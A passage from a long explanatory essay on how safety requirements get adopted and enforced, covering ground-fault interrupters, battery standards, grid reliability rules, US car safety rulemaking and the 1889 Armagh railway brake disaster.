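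A researcher checked this by giving anaesthetised dogs 2,400 shocks through commercial 5 mA GFCIs. None of the 1,600 shocks that passed from one front paw to the other, or from a front paw to a hind paw, caused fibrillation. Of the 800 shocks given through electrodes on opposite sides of the chest, 36 did. He dismissed that result because current rarely takes such a path in a human accident.

UL 943 is a performance requirement, so a manufacturer can use any circuit that trips in time. Dalziel's measurements did not determine the trip level. French and Austrian engineers had chosen 25 to 30 mA, and South Africa settled on 20 mA after it had to take 5 mA devices off the market because they tripped needlessly. A person with 15 mA passing through them may be unable to let go of the conductor, and a 20 mA device will not trip at that current. But with a lower trip level, people may bypass the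 device because it keeps cutting the power. Every appliance leaks a little current, as much as 5 mA in some older American ones, and a GFCI responds to the total.

UL field-tested 100 GFCIs around the United States for eighteen months. They tripped 46 times for what appeared to be genuine faults, 26 times in connection with thunderstorms and 10 times for unknown reasons.

### Swimming pools, then bathrooms, then kitchens

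The code first dealt with GFCIs at swimming pools, where wet skin offers little resistance. Dalziel (1966), in *Electric Shock Hazards of Fresh Water Swimming Pools*, had examined six serious accidents, five of them fatal. The code's 1968 edition recommended GFCIs for sockets near pools, and the 1971 edition required them. (The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, dates a requirement for underwater pool lights to 1968, but the National Bureau of Standards describes only a recommendation that year, about sockets.)

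CPSC's *What Is a GFCI?* gives the later dates for homes:

| Place | Required since |
|---|---|
| Outdoor sockets | 1973 |
| Bathrooms | 1975 |
| Garages | 1978 |
| Kitchens | 1987 |
| Crawl spaces and unfinished basements | 1990 |
| Wet bar sinks | 1993 |
| Laundry and utility sinks | 2005 |

These dates come from the code, and many places adopted the requirements later.

People had noticed the danger in kitchens before 1987. During the revision that led to the 1975 edition, one commenter pointed out that people use hand-held kitchen appliances near water and grounded metal, and that the appliances usually have no ground wire. Another objected, also correctly, that some dishwashers and refrigerators contained heating elements that leaked up to 100 mA, so a GFCI would keep switching them off.

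Building sites prompted a similar argument. The code required GFCIs there from 1974, but that July the federal workplace safety agency postponed enforcement while it reconsidered. Supporters counted 52 deaths on building sites between January 1970 and September 1974 that GFCIs could have prevented. But a New York insurance plan covering about 22 million hours of construction work a year reported no such accidents.

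### Counting the deaths

The usual evidence for GFCIs is the fall in electrocutions since the 1970s. In a yearly series from the Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), electrocutions involving consumer products fell from 562 in 1975 to 40 in 2020. Over the same period, the estimated number of homes with GFCIs rose from 13 million to 75 million.

Part of this fall probably reflects a change in how officials classified deaths. The series drops from 180 consumer deaths in 2001 to 60 in 2002, yet electrocutions of all kinds fell only from 441 to 432. If both figures were right, other electrocutions would have had to rise by 111 in a single year, which is much less likely than a change in classification. CPSC's *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) estimates 90 such deaths in 2020, more than twice ESFI's figure, and finds that the rate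 rose between 2011 and 2020. A major reason for the rise was fractal wood burning, in which people burn patterns into wood with high voltage, often using parts from a microwave oven.

It is safer to stop at 2001, before the break. Between 1975 and 2001, consumer electrocutions in ESFI's series fell by 68 percent. All other electrocutions, including many at work and on power lines, fell by 61 percent. GFCIs in homes could have prevented few of these other deaths, so something else must also have been making electricity safer. ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* estimates that consumer electrocutions would be about twelve times as common if the code did not require GFCIs. That is roughly their 1970s level, so the estimate in effect attributes the whole fall to GFCIs.

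Hair dryers provide better evidence, though for a different requirement. CPSC's *Electrical Safety Awareness Month* (1984) put deaths from hair dryers falling into bath water at about 30 a year, 20 of them children. A voluntary standard introduced protection against immersion in 1987 and strengthened it in 1991. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) compared death rates before and after, allowing for the number of hair dryers in use and the number of homes with GFCIs. The rate fell by an estimated 96.6 percent, which would mean the requirements had prevented about 280 deaths by 2007. The remedy may have spread so quickly because people replace hair dryers far more often than they rewire bathrooms.

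Even so, UL estimated that GFCIs prevent 81 to 95 percent of the deaths they are meant to prevent. In *Economic Considerations*, a memo on whether to extend them to the remaining circuits in new homes, Karels (2003) calculated that wider use could address 47 percent of consumer electrocutions and, using UL's estimate, save 75 to 88 lives a year. The extra devices would cost about $50 per home and bring benefits of $86 to $100 over 40 years, discounted at 3 percent a year. At 7 percent, the costs and benefits were about equal. The calculation depends on the devices still working decades after installation.

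### Safety devices that fail unnoticed

Many GFCIs were not working when home inspectors in ten American cities tested them in 1999 and 2000 for the National Electrical Manufacturers Association. Greene (2004), in *Analysis of GFCI Data*, reports that 8.3 percent of 2,527 socket GFCIs and 14.4 percent of 153 GFCIs built into circuit breakers did not work. Outdoors, where the code had first required GFCIs for homes, 20.3 percent of the socket GFCIs did not work. Most of the inspections were probably for house sales, and Greene suspected that a survey of ordinary homes would have found more failures.

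UL got 90 of the failed devices back and found that 56 percent worked once wired correctly. An installer who swapped two pairs of terminals could leave the socket unprotected even though its test button still seemed to work. Damp and power surges had damaged other devices. A broken GFCI could keep supplying electricity, so the household had no reason to suspect a fault.

These devices could have met every requirement in UL 943 when they left the factory. The standard relied on people pressing the test button every month, which the National Bureau of Standards had written in 1976 appeared impractical to enforce in homes. After the survey, CPSC's engineers asked UL to require that a broken GFCI cut off the power and keep it off. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2001) also called for provisions on self-testing. Opponents replied that people who lost power might plug into an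 unprotected socket. CPSC's engineers called this speculation.

UL tightened its requirements in 2003 and 2006, but CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) still described devices that could fail without warning. Only GFCIs made from 29 June 2015 had to have a self-test function, according to Electrical Contractor's *NEMA and UL Revise GFCI Standard, Phase Out Old GFCIs*, and shops could keep selling the old stock. The change came fourteen years after the engineers' paper, although it required no new legislation.

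### A requirement written for 60 hertz

A performance requirement can also go out of date if its test is designed for a particular kind of product. American mains current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz), and UL 943 set requirements for how a GFCI responds at that frequency only. This was reasonable when most appliance motors ran directly on mains power. Manufacturers have since switched to electronic drives to meet federal energy-efficiency rules, and these drives leak current at thousands of hertz.

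High-frequency current is less dangerous. A leak of 30 mA at 10,000 hertz has about the same effect on the body as 5 mA at 60 hertz. In *Study of High-Frequency Spectrum for 120 V Household Appliances*, Jiang (2023) tested ten GFCI models with a refrigerator that leaked 17.6 mA in total, equivalent to only 1.32 mA after adjusting for the body's lower sensitivity to high frequencies. Six of the GFCIs still cut the power, even though all ten and the refrigerator could have complied with the standard.

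The mismatch became a serious problem when the code's 2020 edition extended the GFCI requirement to outdoor equipment wired directly into the supply, including air conditioners. Bunton, Wright and Minehan (2023), in *Assessment of Incompatibility of HVAC Equipment and Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Breakers*, measured about 14 mA of leakage from a heating and cooling unit in normal operation, of which only 4 mA was at 60 hertz. One GFCI sometimes tripped when the unit started, which is also a safety problem because it can shut off air conditioning during a heatwave.

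In 2022 NFPA adopted an exception for heating and cooling equipment that would last until 1 September 2026. In August 2025 UL added a high-frequency test to UL 943, the first test to show that GFCIs and air conditioners would work together. The committee had made GFCIs compulsory for air conditioners five years earlier. UL Solutions, UL's commercial testing company, reports that devices designed to pass the test are coming onto the market. But in 2026 NFPA proposed extending the exception for another two years, according to Electrical Contractor's *NFPA Could Allow More Time for Outdoor GFCIs* (2026). In August builders were still preparing for the original deadline, and NAHB's *Sept. 1 Deadline Looms for Code Changes on Outdoor Outlets, GFCIs* (2026) pointed them to a less sensitive class of GFCI that the code's 2026 edition permits instead.

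### Lithium batteries: a quick standard and a slow law

UL can also write a standard quickly. In late 2015 hoverboards, self-balancing scooters that were a popular Christmas present that year, began catching fire in people's homes. An overheated lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, in which chemical reactions inside it release more heat and flammable gas and set off the cells next to it. UL had requirements ready in early 2016. The standard, UL 2272, covers the battery, the charger and the drive circuit together, because a good battery can still catch fire if the wrong charger overcharges it.

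UL 2272 was voluntary, but in February 2016 CPSC warned manufacturers, importers and shops that it would consider hoverboards defective if they did not meet the standard. That July, ten companies recalled about half a million hoverboards. Well under a year after the fires, there was a standard that sellers could not safely ignore. CPSC used its existing power over defective products, so it did not have to write a new regulation.

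By 2020, UL had published a standard for the electrical systems of e-bikes, UL 2849, but sellers did not have to follow it. In New York City, many delivery workers charged their bikes at home, and fires became common. A city law that took effect in September 2023 banned the sale or rental of e-bikes, electric scooters and their batteries unless an accredited laboratory had certified them to the relevant UL standard.

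The city's fire department counted 268 lithium-ion battery fires and 18 deaths in 2023, then 277 fires and six deaths in 2024. The fall in deaths is encouraging, but the law can't explain all of it, because the number of fires did not fall. The fire department was also warning people not to charge batteries near their front doors, and yearly death counts this small can change a lot by chance. A ban on sales also doesn't cover the uncertified batteries people already own.

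A city also has little control over what its residents order from elsewhere. By the end of April 2025, the US House of Representatives had twice passed a bill directing CPSC to turn the UL battery standards into a federal rule, but the Senate had not passed it.

### The power grid: rules without penalties

The electricity industry had detailed rules for its own network decades before anyone could enforce them. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, utilities set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary operating rules.

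On 14 August 2003 a failed alarm system left operators at an Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, unaware that their network was in trouble. Three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Other lines then overloaded and shut down, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

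A panel advising the US Department of Energy had recommended mandatory rules in 1998, after two large blackouts in the western states. Congress passed the necessary law in July 2005, the president signed it in August, and the first standards became enforceable in the United States on 18 June 2007. That was a little under four years after the August 2003 blackout and about nine years after the panel's recommendation.

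Some of the delay came from the wording. NERC had written its old policies as guidance for engineers who wanted to cooperate, but a regulator needs a definite requirement before it can fine a company, so NERC rewrote them as numbered standards. The tree standard required each company to set minimum distances between its lines and the vegetation, no smaller than those in a published engineering standard, so that an inspector could measure the gap. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC submitted and held back the other 24 pending more information. Many of those 24 left regional organisations to fill in the criteria.

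## Turning a requirement into law: car safety rules

Most of NERC's standards became enforceable within two years of the law that authorised them. American car safety rules have often taken much longer, although the federal government has had the power to make them since 1966.

### The 1966 Act

Car crashes usually kill one or two people at a time, so no single crash prompted safety rules the way the Grover explosion did for boilers. By the mid-1960s, about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Most people blamed drivers, and the usual remedy was to teach them to drive better. Some doctors and engineers argued that crashes would continue even if drivers were better trained, and that stronger door locks and collapsible steering columns would help people survive them.

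In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee the following March. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the Act. Its first standards were due by 31 January 1967, and Congress told it to base them on existing ones, chiefly those for cars the government bought. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst) says that Congress expected the agency, after that, to make carmakers develop safety equipment they would not otherwise have sold.

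To make a new standard, NHTSA first publishes a proposal, including the test it intends to use, and invites public comments. Its staff estimate the costs and benefits, and the White House budget office reviews the estimate. Presidents added this review, which the 1966 Act did not require, from the mid-1970s, and Ronald Reagan made it much stricter in 1981. NHTSA then publishes a final rule, which carmakers and others can challenge in a federal appeals court before anyone has tried to comply with it. If the rule survives, it usually applies to a rising share of each maker's new cars over several years. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA buys some and tests them.

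### "Practicable" and "objective"

Under the Act, a standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". In 1972 a federal appeals court explained that "objective" meant a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and that the result must come from an instrument rather than somebody's opinion. NHTSA could not, for example, require a fuel tank to be "reasonably safe". A process requirement like those in IEC 62304, the medical software standard, would also be hard to write in these terms, because an inspector would be judging how the maker worked instead of measuring the car.

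The 1972 case concerned a crash test for restraints that protect people automatically. The court accepted NHTSA's evidence that such restraints were worth having, but it would not let the requirement take effect until NHTSA had a better crash-test dummy. NHTSA had described the dummy so loosely that two dummies could fit the description and give different readings. Similarly, in 1998 another court excused Chrysler from a recall because the standard for seat-belt anchorages had not made clear how NHTSA would test them.

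A standard is practicable if carmakers can reasonably meet it. Showing this is difficult for a regulator that wants to require new technology, because the best evidence that a device works comes from vehicles that already have it. In 1970 NHTSA announced that it would require heavy trucks to stop from 60 miles per hour within about 217 feet without locking their wheels, which meant fitting antilock brakes. By 1976 it had relaxed the distance to 293 feet. In 1978 a court still struck down the requirement and asked for better evidence from trucks in use.

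American manufacturers then had little reason to produce that evidence. One manufacturer's output of antilock units fell from about 180,000 a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. Manufacturers in Europe and Australia kept making them, and NHTSA used their experience to support a new antilock rule in 1995. In 2009 it set a stopping distance of 250 feet for most tractor-trailers, close to what it had proposed almost forty years earlier.

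The court had some reason to be careful, because antilock brakes that fail on a loaded truck are dangerous. But it could have allowed a small phase-in, which would have produced the evidence it wanted.

### Airbags

Standard 208 required seat belts in new cars from the start, but most people did not wear them. The government therefore proposed "passive" restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. These included airbags and door-mounted seat belts that close around the occupant when the door shuts.

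Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject by the time it reached the Supreme Court. These were the main steps, before and after:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Standard 208 requires seat belts |
| 1969 | Department of Transportation proposes passive restraints |
| 1972 | Rule requires them in cars built after August 1975 |
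| 1976 | Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it, starting with large cars in model year 1982 |
| October 1981 | NHTSA withdraws it |
| June 1983 | Supreme Court overturns the withdrawal |
| 1984 | New rule phases in passive restraints from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress orders NHTSA to require airbags |
| Model year 1998 | All new cars must have front airbags |

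Much of the early delay came from a different device, the "ignition interlock", which prevented a car from starting unless the people in front had fastened their belts. Carmakers could fit interlocks until passive restraints became compulsory, and most chose them for their 1974 models. Safety advocates thought interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated them and complained to Congress, which banned NHTSA from requiring either interlocks or warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. Two years later, Coleman suspended the passive restraint rule because he expected a similar reaction, though he thought the restraints themselves were feasible and affordable.

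When NHTSA withdrew the rule in 1981, American carmakers were in serious financial trouble and Reagan had promised them relief from regulation. NHTSA's stated reason was that the rule would no longer do much good. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave detached. The rule would cost about $1 billion, and NHTSA could not confidently predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points.

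The insurer State Farm sued. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to discuss an obvious alternative. If detachable belts did not work, it could stop accepting them and require airbags, which it still believed to be effective. White's opinion also established that an agency must give good reasons for withdrawing a rule, just as it must for making one, though an agency has much less to explain if it never makes a rule.

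The court did not order NHTSA to require airbags, and the 1984 rule still let carmakers choose. According to a Justice Department brief, the rule phased in passive restraints over four years, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed strong enough seat-belt laws by April 1989. Too few states did, but many passed some kind of belt law. These laws probably mattered more than airbags. NHTSA later estimated that seat belts had saved about 330,000 lives by 2012 and airbags about 43,000.

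By the time Congress ordered NHTSA to require airbags, carmakers already planned to put them on both the driver's and passenger's sides of 90 percent of their cars by model year 1995. The airbags then began to kill children. NHTSA's crash test put an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a car that hit a wall at 30 miles per hour. To protect the dummy, an airbag had to inflate very fast. A small child leaning towards the dashboard, or a baby in a rear-facing seat, could be close enough for the inflating bag to break their neck, even in a minor crash.

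By 2008, airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, most of them children in the passenger seat or small adults. Airbags had saved far more people than that, but children had gained little from a device designed around an unbelted man. As with asbestos, the original test had measured only the danger it was written to address. NHTSA allowed weaker airbags in March 1997. Congress ordered a redesign in 1998, and NHTSA's new rule of May 2000 added tests with dummies representing small women and children of different ages. Carmakers could pass by making the airbag inflate more gently or by fitting a sensor that switched it off when a child was in the seat. The new tests applied to all new cars by September 2006.

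### Fuel tanks and the Ford Pinto

The rule on fuel tanks in rear-end crashes came before the scandal over the Ford Pinto, though many accounts credit the scandal for it. The Pinto was a small car whose tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind.

The first fuel-tank standard took effect in January 1968 and covered only frontal crashes. A year later, before the Pinto went on sale in September 1970, the agency proposed a rear-impact test at 20 miles per hour. In March 1974 it issued a final rule with a tougher test, in which a heavy moving barrier hits the back of the car at 30 miles per hour. The car may leak no more than one ounce of fuel before it stops moving and five ounces in the next five minutes. That October Congress wrote the standard into law, which made it harder for the agency to weaken. Cars had to pass the rear test from September 1976.

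*Mother Jones* magazine published its exposé of the Pinto in the summer of 1977. In February 1978 a California jury awarded heavy punitive damages against Ford over a fatal fire in 1972. By then the rule had been in force for more than a year, but it did not cover older cars. The scandal led Ford to recall about 1.5 million of these older Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats for retrofitting in June 1978, after NHTSA had linked 27 deaths to rear-impact fires in Pintos.

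The magazine also made famous a Ford calculation that set the value of burned people against the cost of a repair. Ford had sent it to NHTSA in 1973 while arguing against a proposed limit on leaks when a car rolls over. It covered all American cars and light trucks, not just Pintos, and did not deal with rear-end crashes:

- Benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = about $49.5 million
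- Costs: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

The value of $200,000 per life came from NHTSA. Cost-benefit review encourages arguments like Ford's, and carmakers still make them. The result depends heavily on the number of deaths, which a manufacturer has reason to estimate low.

### Tyre pressure

In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. The tread was peeling off at speed, and the Explorers often rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act without opposition within about two months of the recall.

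The Act made manufacturers send NHTSA regular reports on deaths, injuries, property damage and complaints that might indicate a defect. It also required NHTSA to update its strength tests for car tyres, which had been written more than thirty years earlier, before radial tyres became universal. Finally, it required a system to warn drivers when a tyre was significantly underinflated. NHTSA had considered such a warning in the 1970s and dropped the idea in 1981, when the available devices were unreliable or expensive.

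Carmakers could choose between two technologies. A direct system has a pressure sensor in each tyre. An indirect system uses the antilock brakes' wheel-speed sensors to detect a soft tyre, which is slightly smaller and so turns faster than the others. It can't detect when all four tyres lose air together, because their speeds don't differ.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved each year | 124 | 79 |
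| Injuries prevented or reduced each year | 8,722 | 5,176 |
| Cost per car | $66 | $13, if the car already has antilock brakes |
| Share of cases detected | All | About half |

NHTSA proposed a rule in July 2001 and then drafted a final version that, after four years, would have allowed only direct systems. The White House budget office sent it back. John Graham, the official in charge, argued that allowing indirect systems would encourage carmakers to fit antilock brakes to more cars. NHTSA replied that nobody would spend $240 on antilock brakes to save $53 on a pressure warning, and that it also had no reliable evidence that antilock brakes reduced deaths in cars. The final rule of June 2002 was a compromise that allowed both systems for the first three years. Manufacturers using the indirect system had to state in the owner's manual that it might miss half of all cases.

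Safety groups and others sued, and in August 2003 a federal appeals court struck down the indirect option because Congress had asked for a warning when "a tire" was underinflated, and the indirect system failed to give one half the time. NHTSA reissued the rule without that option in April 2005, and all new cars had to comply by September 2007. The case strengthened the rule but delayed it by almost two years. NHTSA's administrator told Congress in 2005 that if the agency's original proposal had gone through, all vehicles would already have the warning.

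The estimates of lives saved are fairly weak. They relied on a single study for how often soft tyres cause crashes, because NHTSA had no crash data that recorded tyre pressure. Carmakers might have persuaded a court to reject the whole rule under the ordinary tests of reasonableness, but they had little chance of doing so because Congress had ordered NHTSA to make one.

### Reversing cameras

Congress again gave a direct order after reversing cars killed children. In October 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a doctor on Long Island, backed over his two-year-old son Cameron in their driveway. A member of Congress introduced a bill the next year, but NHTSA opposed it, partly because of the cost. Its administrator, Jeffrey Runge, told a House subcommittee in 2005 that the numbers made it "a little tough to justify". Parents brought pictures to the hearings and went on television. In one televised demonstration,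 seventeen children were hidden in the blind spot behind a single vehicle.

The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act became law in February 2008 and gave NHTSA three years to write a rule on what drivers must be able to see behind them. The Department of Transportation extended the deadline repeatedly, and safety groups sued in September 2013. NHTSA issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before a court was due to hear the case. The rule requires that drivers be able to see a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the vehicle, which in practice requires a camera. It applied to 10 percent of new vehicles from May 2016, 40 percent from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018.

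NHTSA estimated that reversing vehicles killed about 210 people a year. It expected the rule to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had a camera, which will take decades. A camera would cost about $43 to $45 in a car that already had a screen, and $132 to $142 in one without. Each life saved would cost between $15.9 million and $26.3 million. Mashaw and Harfst compare this with the $6.1 million at which NHTSA then valued a life, and call the rule almost certainly one of the agency's least cost-efficient. NHTSA argued that its usual method left out something important, because the driver is often the victim's parent or grandparent.

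The delay made the rule look cheaper. Built-in cameras were available on about 5 percent of cars in 2005 and were standard or optional on 85 percent by 2014, mostly because people wanted help with parking. NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without a rule, so it could attribute to the rule only the cost of adding them to the rest. It could also claim fewer lives saved, and neither figure includes the children who died while NHTSA was missing its deadlines.

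### From rules to recalls

The camera rule took eleven and a half years from Cameron Gulbransen's death, even with a law ordering NHTSA to make it. Mashaw and Harfst think the courts are largely responsible for this kind of slowness. Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten cases challenging its rules, including those on passive restraints and truck brakes. In the same period it won a series of cases about recalls.

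A recall is much easier to defend in court than a rule. NHTSA has to show that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts have failed. It does not need to know why they failed, show that anyone has been hurt, or do a cost-benefit analysis. Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA adapted to this difference. Lawyers and economists gained influence over its engineers, it made few important rules between 1974 and the end of the century, and recalls increased. Manufacturers recalled about 162 million vehicles and items of equipment for defects in the two decades to 1985, and 641 million in the three decades after that. The number of vehicles on the road grew much more slowly.

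The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputed this account in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He agreed that NHTSA issued fewer rules after its first decade, with the average falling from 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86. But he said that it still issued a substantial number, and that recalls had not risen after it lost court cases over rules or won them over recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting documents reveals little, because most of the later rules barely changed cars.

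They are probably right about the decline in ambitious rules, but the courts were only one cause. Reagan's appointees kept sending proposals back for more research. One NHTSA engineer recalled that the administrator returned a proposal for a one-dollar child seat hook and asked for one costing 97 cents. In Congress, John Dingell, whose district included Ford's headquarters, blocked car safety bills for years as chairman of the relevant House committee. The early rules were also the easiest to write, since Congress had told NHTSA to start from existing standards. And some of the growth in recalls came too early to be a response to court victories. NHTSA influenced 19 percent of vehicle recalls in 1966–70 and 61 percent in 1971–75, but most of the victories came after 1975.

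When NHTSA did return to making rules, it often required what carmakers were already doing. One example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. In September 2006 NHTSA proposed requiring it, and it issued the final rule only seven months later. Carmakers had already fitted it to 29 percent of their 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, and 98 percent of existing systems met the new standard. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that without the rule it would have reached every new car between 2012 and 2015. The rule may still have saved lives by bringing that date forward and covering the last few models to get it, which are often the cheapest.

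Mashaw and Harfst also use NHTSA's figures to argue that safety standards explain only a small part of the fall in road deaths. Deaths of vehicle occupants fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. NHTSA estimated that without the safety technology it studied, the rate would still have fallen to 1.96, so about 70 percent of the fall would have happened anyway. But by the same estimate, the technology prevented 58 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in 2012 ((1.96 − 0.82) ÷ 1.96). Manufacturers adopted some of that technology voluntarily, so not all of that reduction was due to the standards.

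A recall can repair cars people already own, which a standard for new cars cannot do. The largest recalls covered tens of millions of American vehicles because the inflators in their airbags, made by the Japanese company Takata, could explode and throw metal at the driver. But about a quarter of recalled vehicles never get the repair.

However, a recall can only correct a defect. In 1988 NHTSA lost a case against General Motors over cars that NHTSA said were defective because their rear wheels locked too early under braking. NHTSA had found no broken part, and the cars skidded no more than comparable models from other makers. The court ruled that if NHTSA wanted all cars to brake better, it had to make a rule. Recalls can also achieve only so much because defects cause few crashes. A 2008 survey for Congress attributed 2.4 percent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, including worn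 tyres and poor maintenance. One econometric study found that recalling a model cut its accidents by about 10 percent, but critics say the study did not rule out other explanations.

Toyota's problems with unintended acceleration show how a recall can take the place of a rule. In August 2009 four people died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of their Lexus. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals. In April 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, in all new cars. It never issued a final rule. Most carmakers were already fitting overrides, so the lack of a rule probably had little effect on new cars, but a manufacturer could leave the override out without breaking a federal standard.

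### Automatic emergency braking

NHTSA's most ambitious recent rule is on automatic emergency braking, in which a car uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make a basic version standard equipment by 2022, and almost all new cars now have one. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to set a performance standard.

NHTSA issued the resulting rule in May 2024 and amended it later that year in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Systems must operate at up to 90 miles per hour when there is a vehicle ahead and at up to 45 when there is a pedestrian, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). In tests at lower speeds, including some in the dark, the car must not touch the obstacle. NHTSA expected the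 rule to save at least 360 lives a year and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

The insurers' research institute, IIHS, had asked for a standard on pedestrian detection after finding that existing systems performed badly in the dark. Its president, David Harkey, welcomed the rule but told Carrier Management (2024) that the long wait was unnecessary. Carmakers thought the rule went too far. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review it in January 2025. The same month, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) postponed the amendments' effective date. In April 2026, carmakers did not know whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

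On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In early tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

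NHTSA's test results support a delay only if carmakers cannot solve the problem by 2029. IIHS wanted a rule because the systems performed badly in the dark, and a later deadline gives carmakers less reason to improve them quickly. The risk of false alarms, on which NHTSA has requested data, is a better reason for caution, since a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway can cause a crash. NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency issues another final rule.

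## Getting a known remedy installed: railway brakes and train control

NHTSA's emergency braking rule applies only to new cars, and a car with the equipment is safer even if no other car has it. Railway safety equipment is harder to introduce. A brake that works along the whole train needs parts on every carriage. A device that stops a train at a red signal needs parts on both the train and the track, and another company may own the track. Railways also keep their trains and signals for decades, so much of the work is retrofitting.

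### The runaway carriages at Armagh

On 12 June 1889 a train full of Sunday school children and other excursionists left Armagh, in what is now Northern Ireland, for Warrenpoint on the coast. The driver had expected 13 vehicles but found 15, and he told the stationmaster that his engine could not pull them. He then changed his mind, and the train stalled about 200 yards from the top of a long hill. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson investigated for the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, and his report appears in its *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*.

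The railway's clerk in charge, a Mr Elliott, decided to take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. The train had a vacuum brake, which the driver applied by sucking air out of a pipe that ran from the engine to the last carriage. This "non-automatic" type worked only while the pipe was in one piece. Once a porter had uncoupled the carriages and pulled the pipe apart, only a hand brake in the guard's compartment and some stones behind the wheels held the rear ten.

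To get moving again, the driver had to let his engine roll back slightly. It bumped the carriages behind, and they crushed the stones and began to move. They ran a mile and a half downhill, reached about 40 miles an hour and hit the next passenger train, which was on its way up. By the time Hutchinson finished his report on 8 July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under.

With an automatic vacuum brake, the engine instead maintains a vacuum in the pipe to hold the brakes off, and air entering the pipe puts them on. Uncoupling the carriages breaks the pipe and lets air in, so the brakes come on by themselves. Hutchinson concluded that with this type of brake, the ten carriages would have stayed where they were, however hard the engine bumped them.

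He also repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train, and this time the hand brake held all ten carriages without stones behind the rear wheels. He therefore thought that on the day of the accident the guard had not fully applied the brake, or that a passenger riding in the guard's compartment had turned the handle. The company's rule book already told guards not to leave their vans until they were sure the brake would hold. Hutchinson put most of the blame on Elliott, who had called the guard away. An automatic brake would have protected the passengers even though nobody followed the rule.

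Hutchinson also considered the block system, in which signalmen keep each train out of a section of line until the previous one has left it. The Armagh line didn't use it, and the second train had set off about 20 minutes after the first. Under the block system, the second train would still have been standing at Armagh station. The runaway carriages would have slowed on the level track outside the station, then hit either a stationary engine or the buffers at the end of a goods siding. The block system would not have prevented the crash, but Hutchinson expected that it would have made it much less deadly.

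### Twelve years of advice

The Board of Trade had been recommending automatic brakes for years. On 30 August 1877 it sent the railway companies a circular that set out its conditions for brakes and urged them to decide immediately. Four years later, only 11 percent of passenger carriages in the United Kingdom had brakes that met the conditions, and seven of the 90 companies had adopted them, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

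The Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which ran the Armagh line, had itself been warned in 1878, when Hutchinson investigated a collision between two halves of one of its trains and told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company's secretary replied that it was only trying out the non-automatic brake and had not made a final choice. In July 1889, according to Hansard, a minister confirmed to Parliament that the company had used the non-automatic brake ever since.

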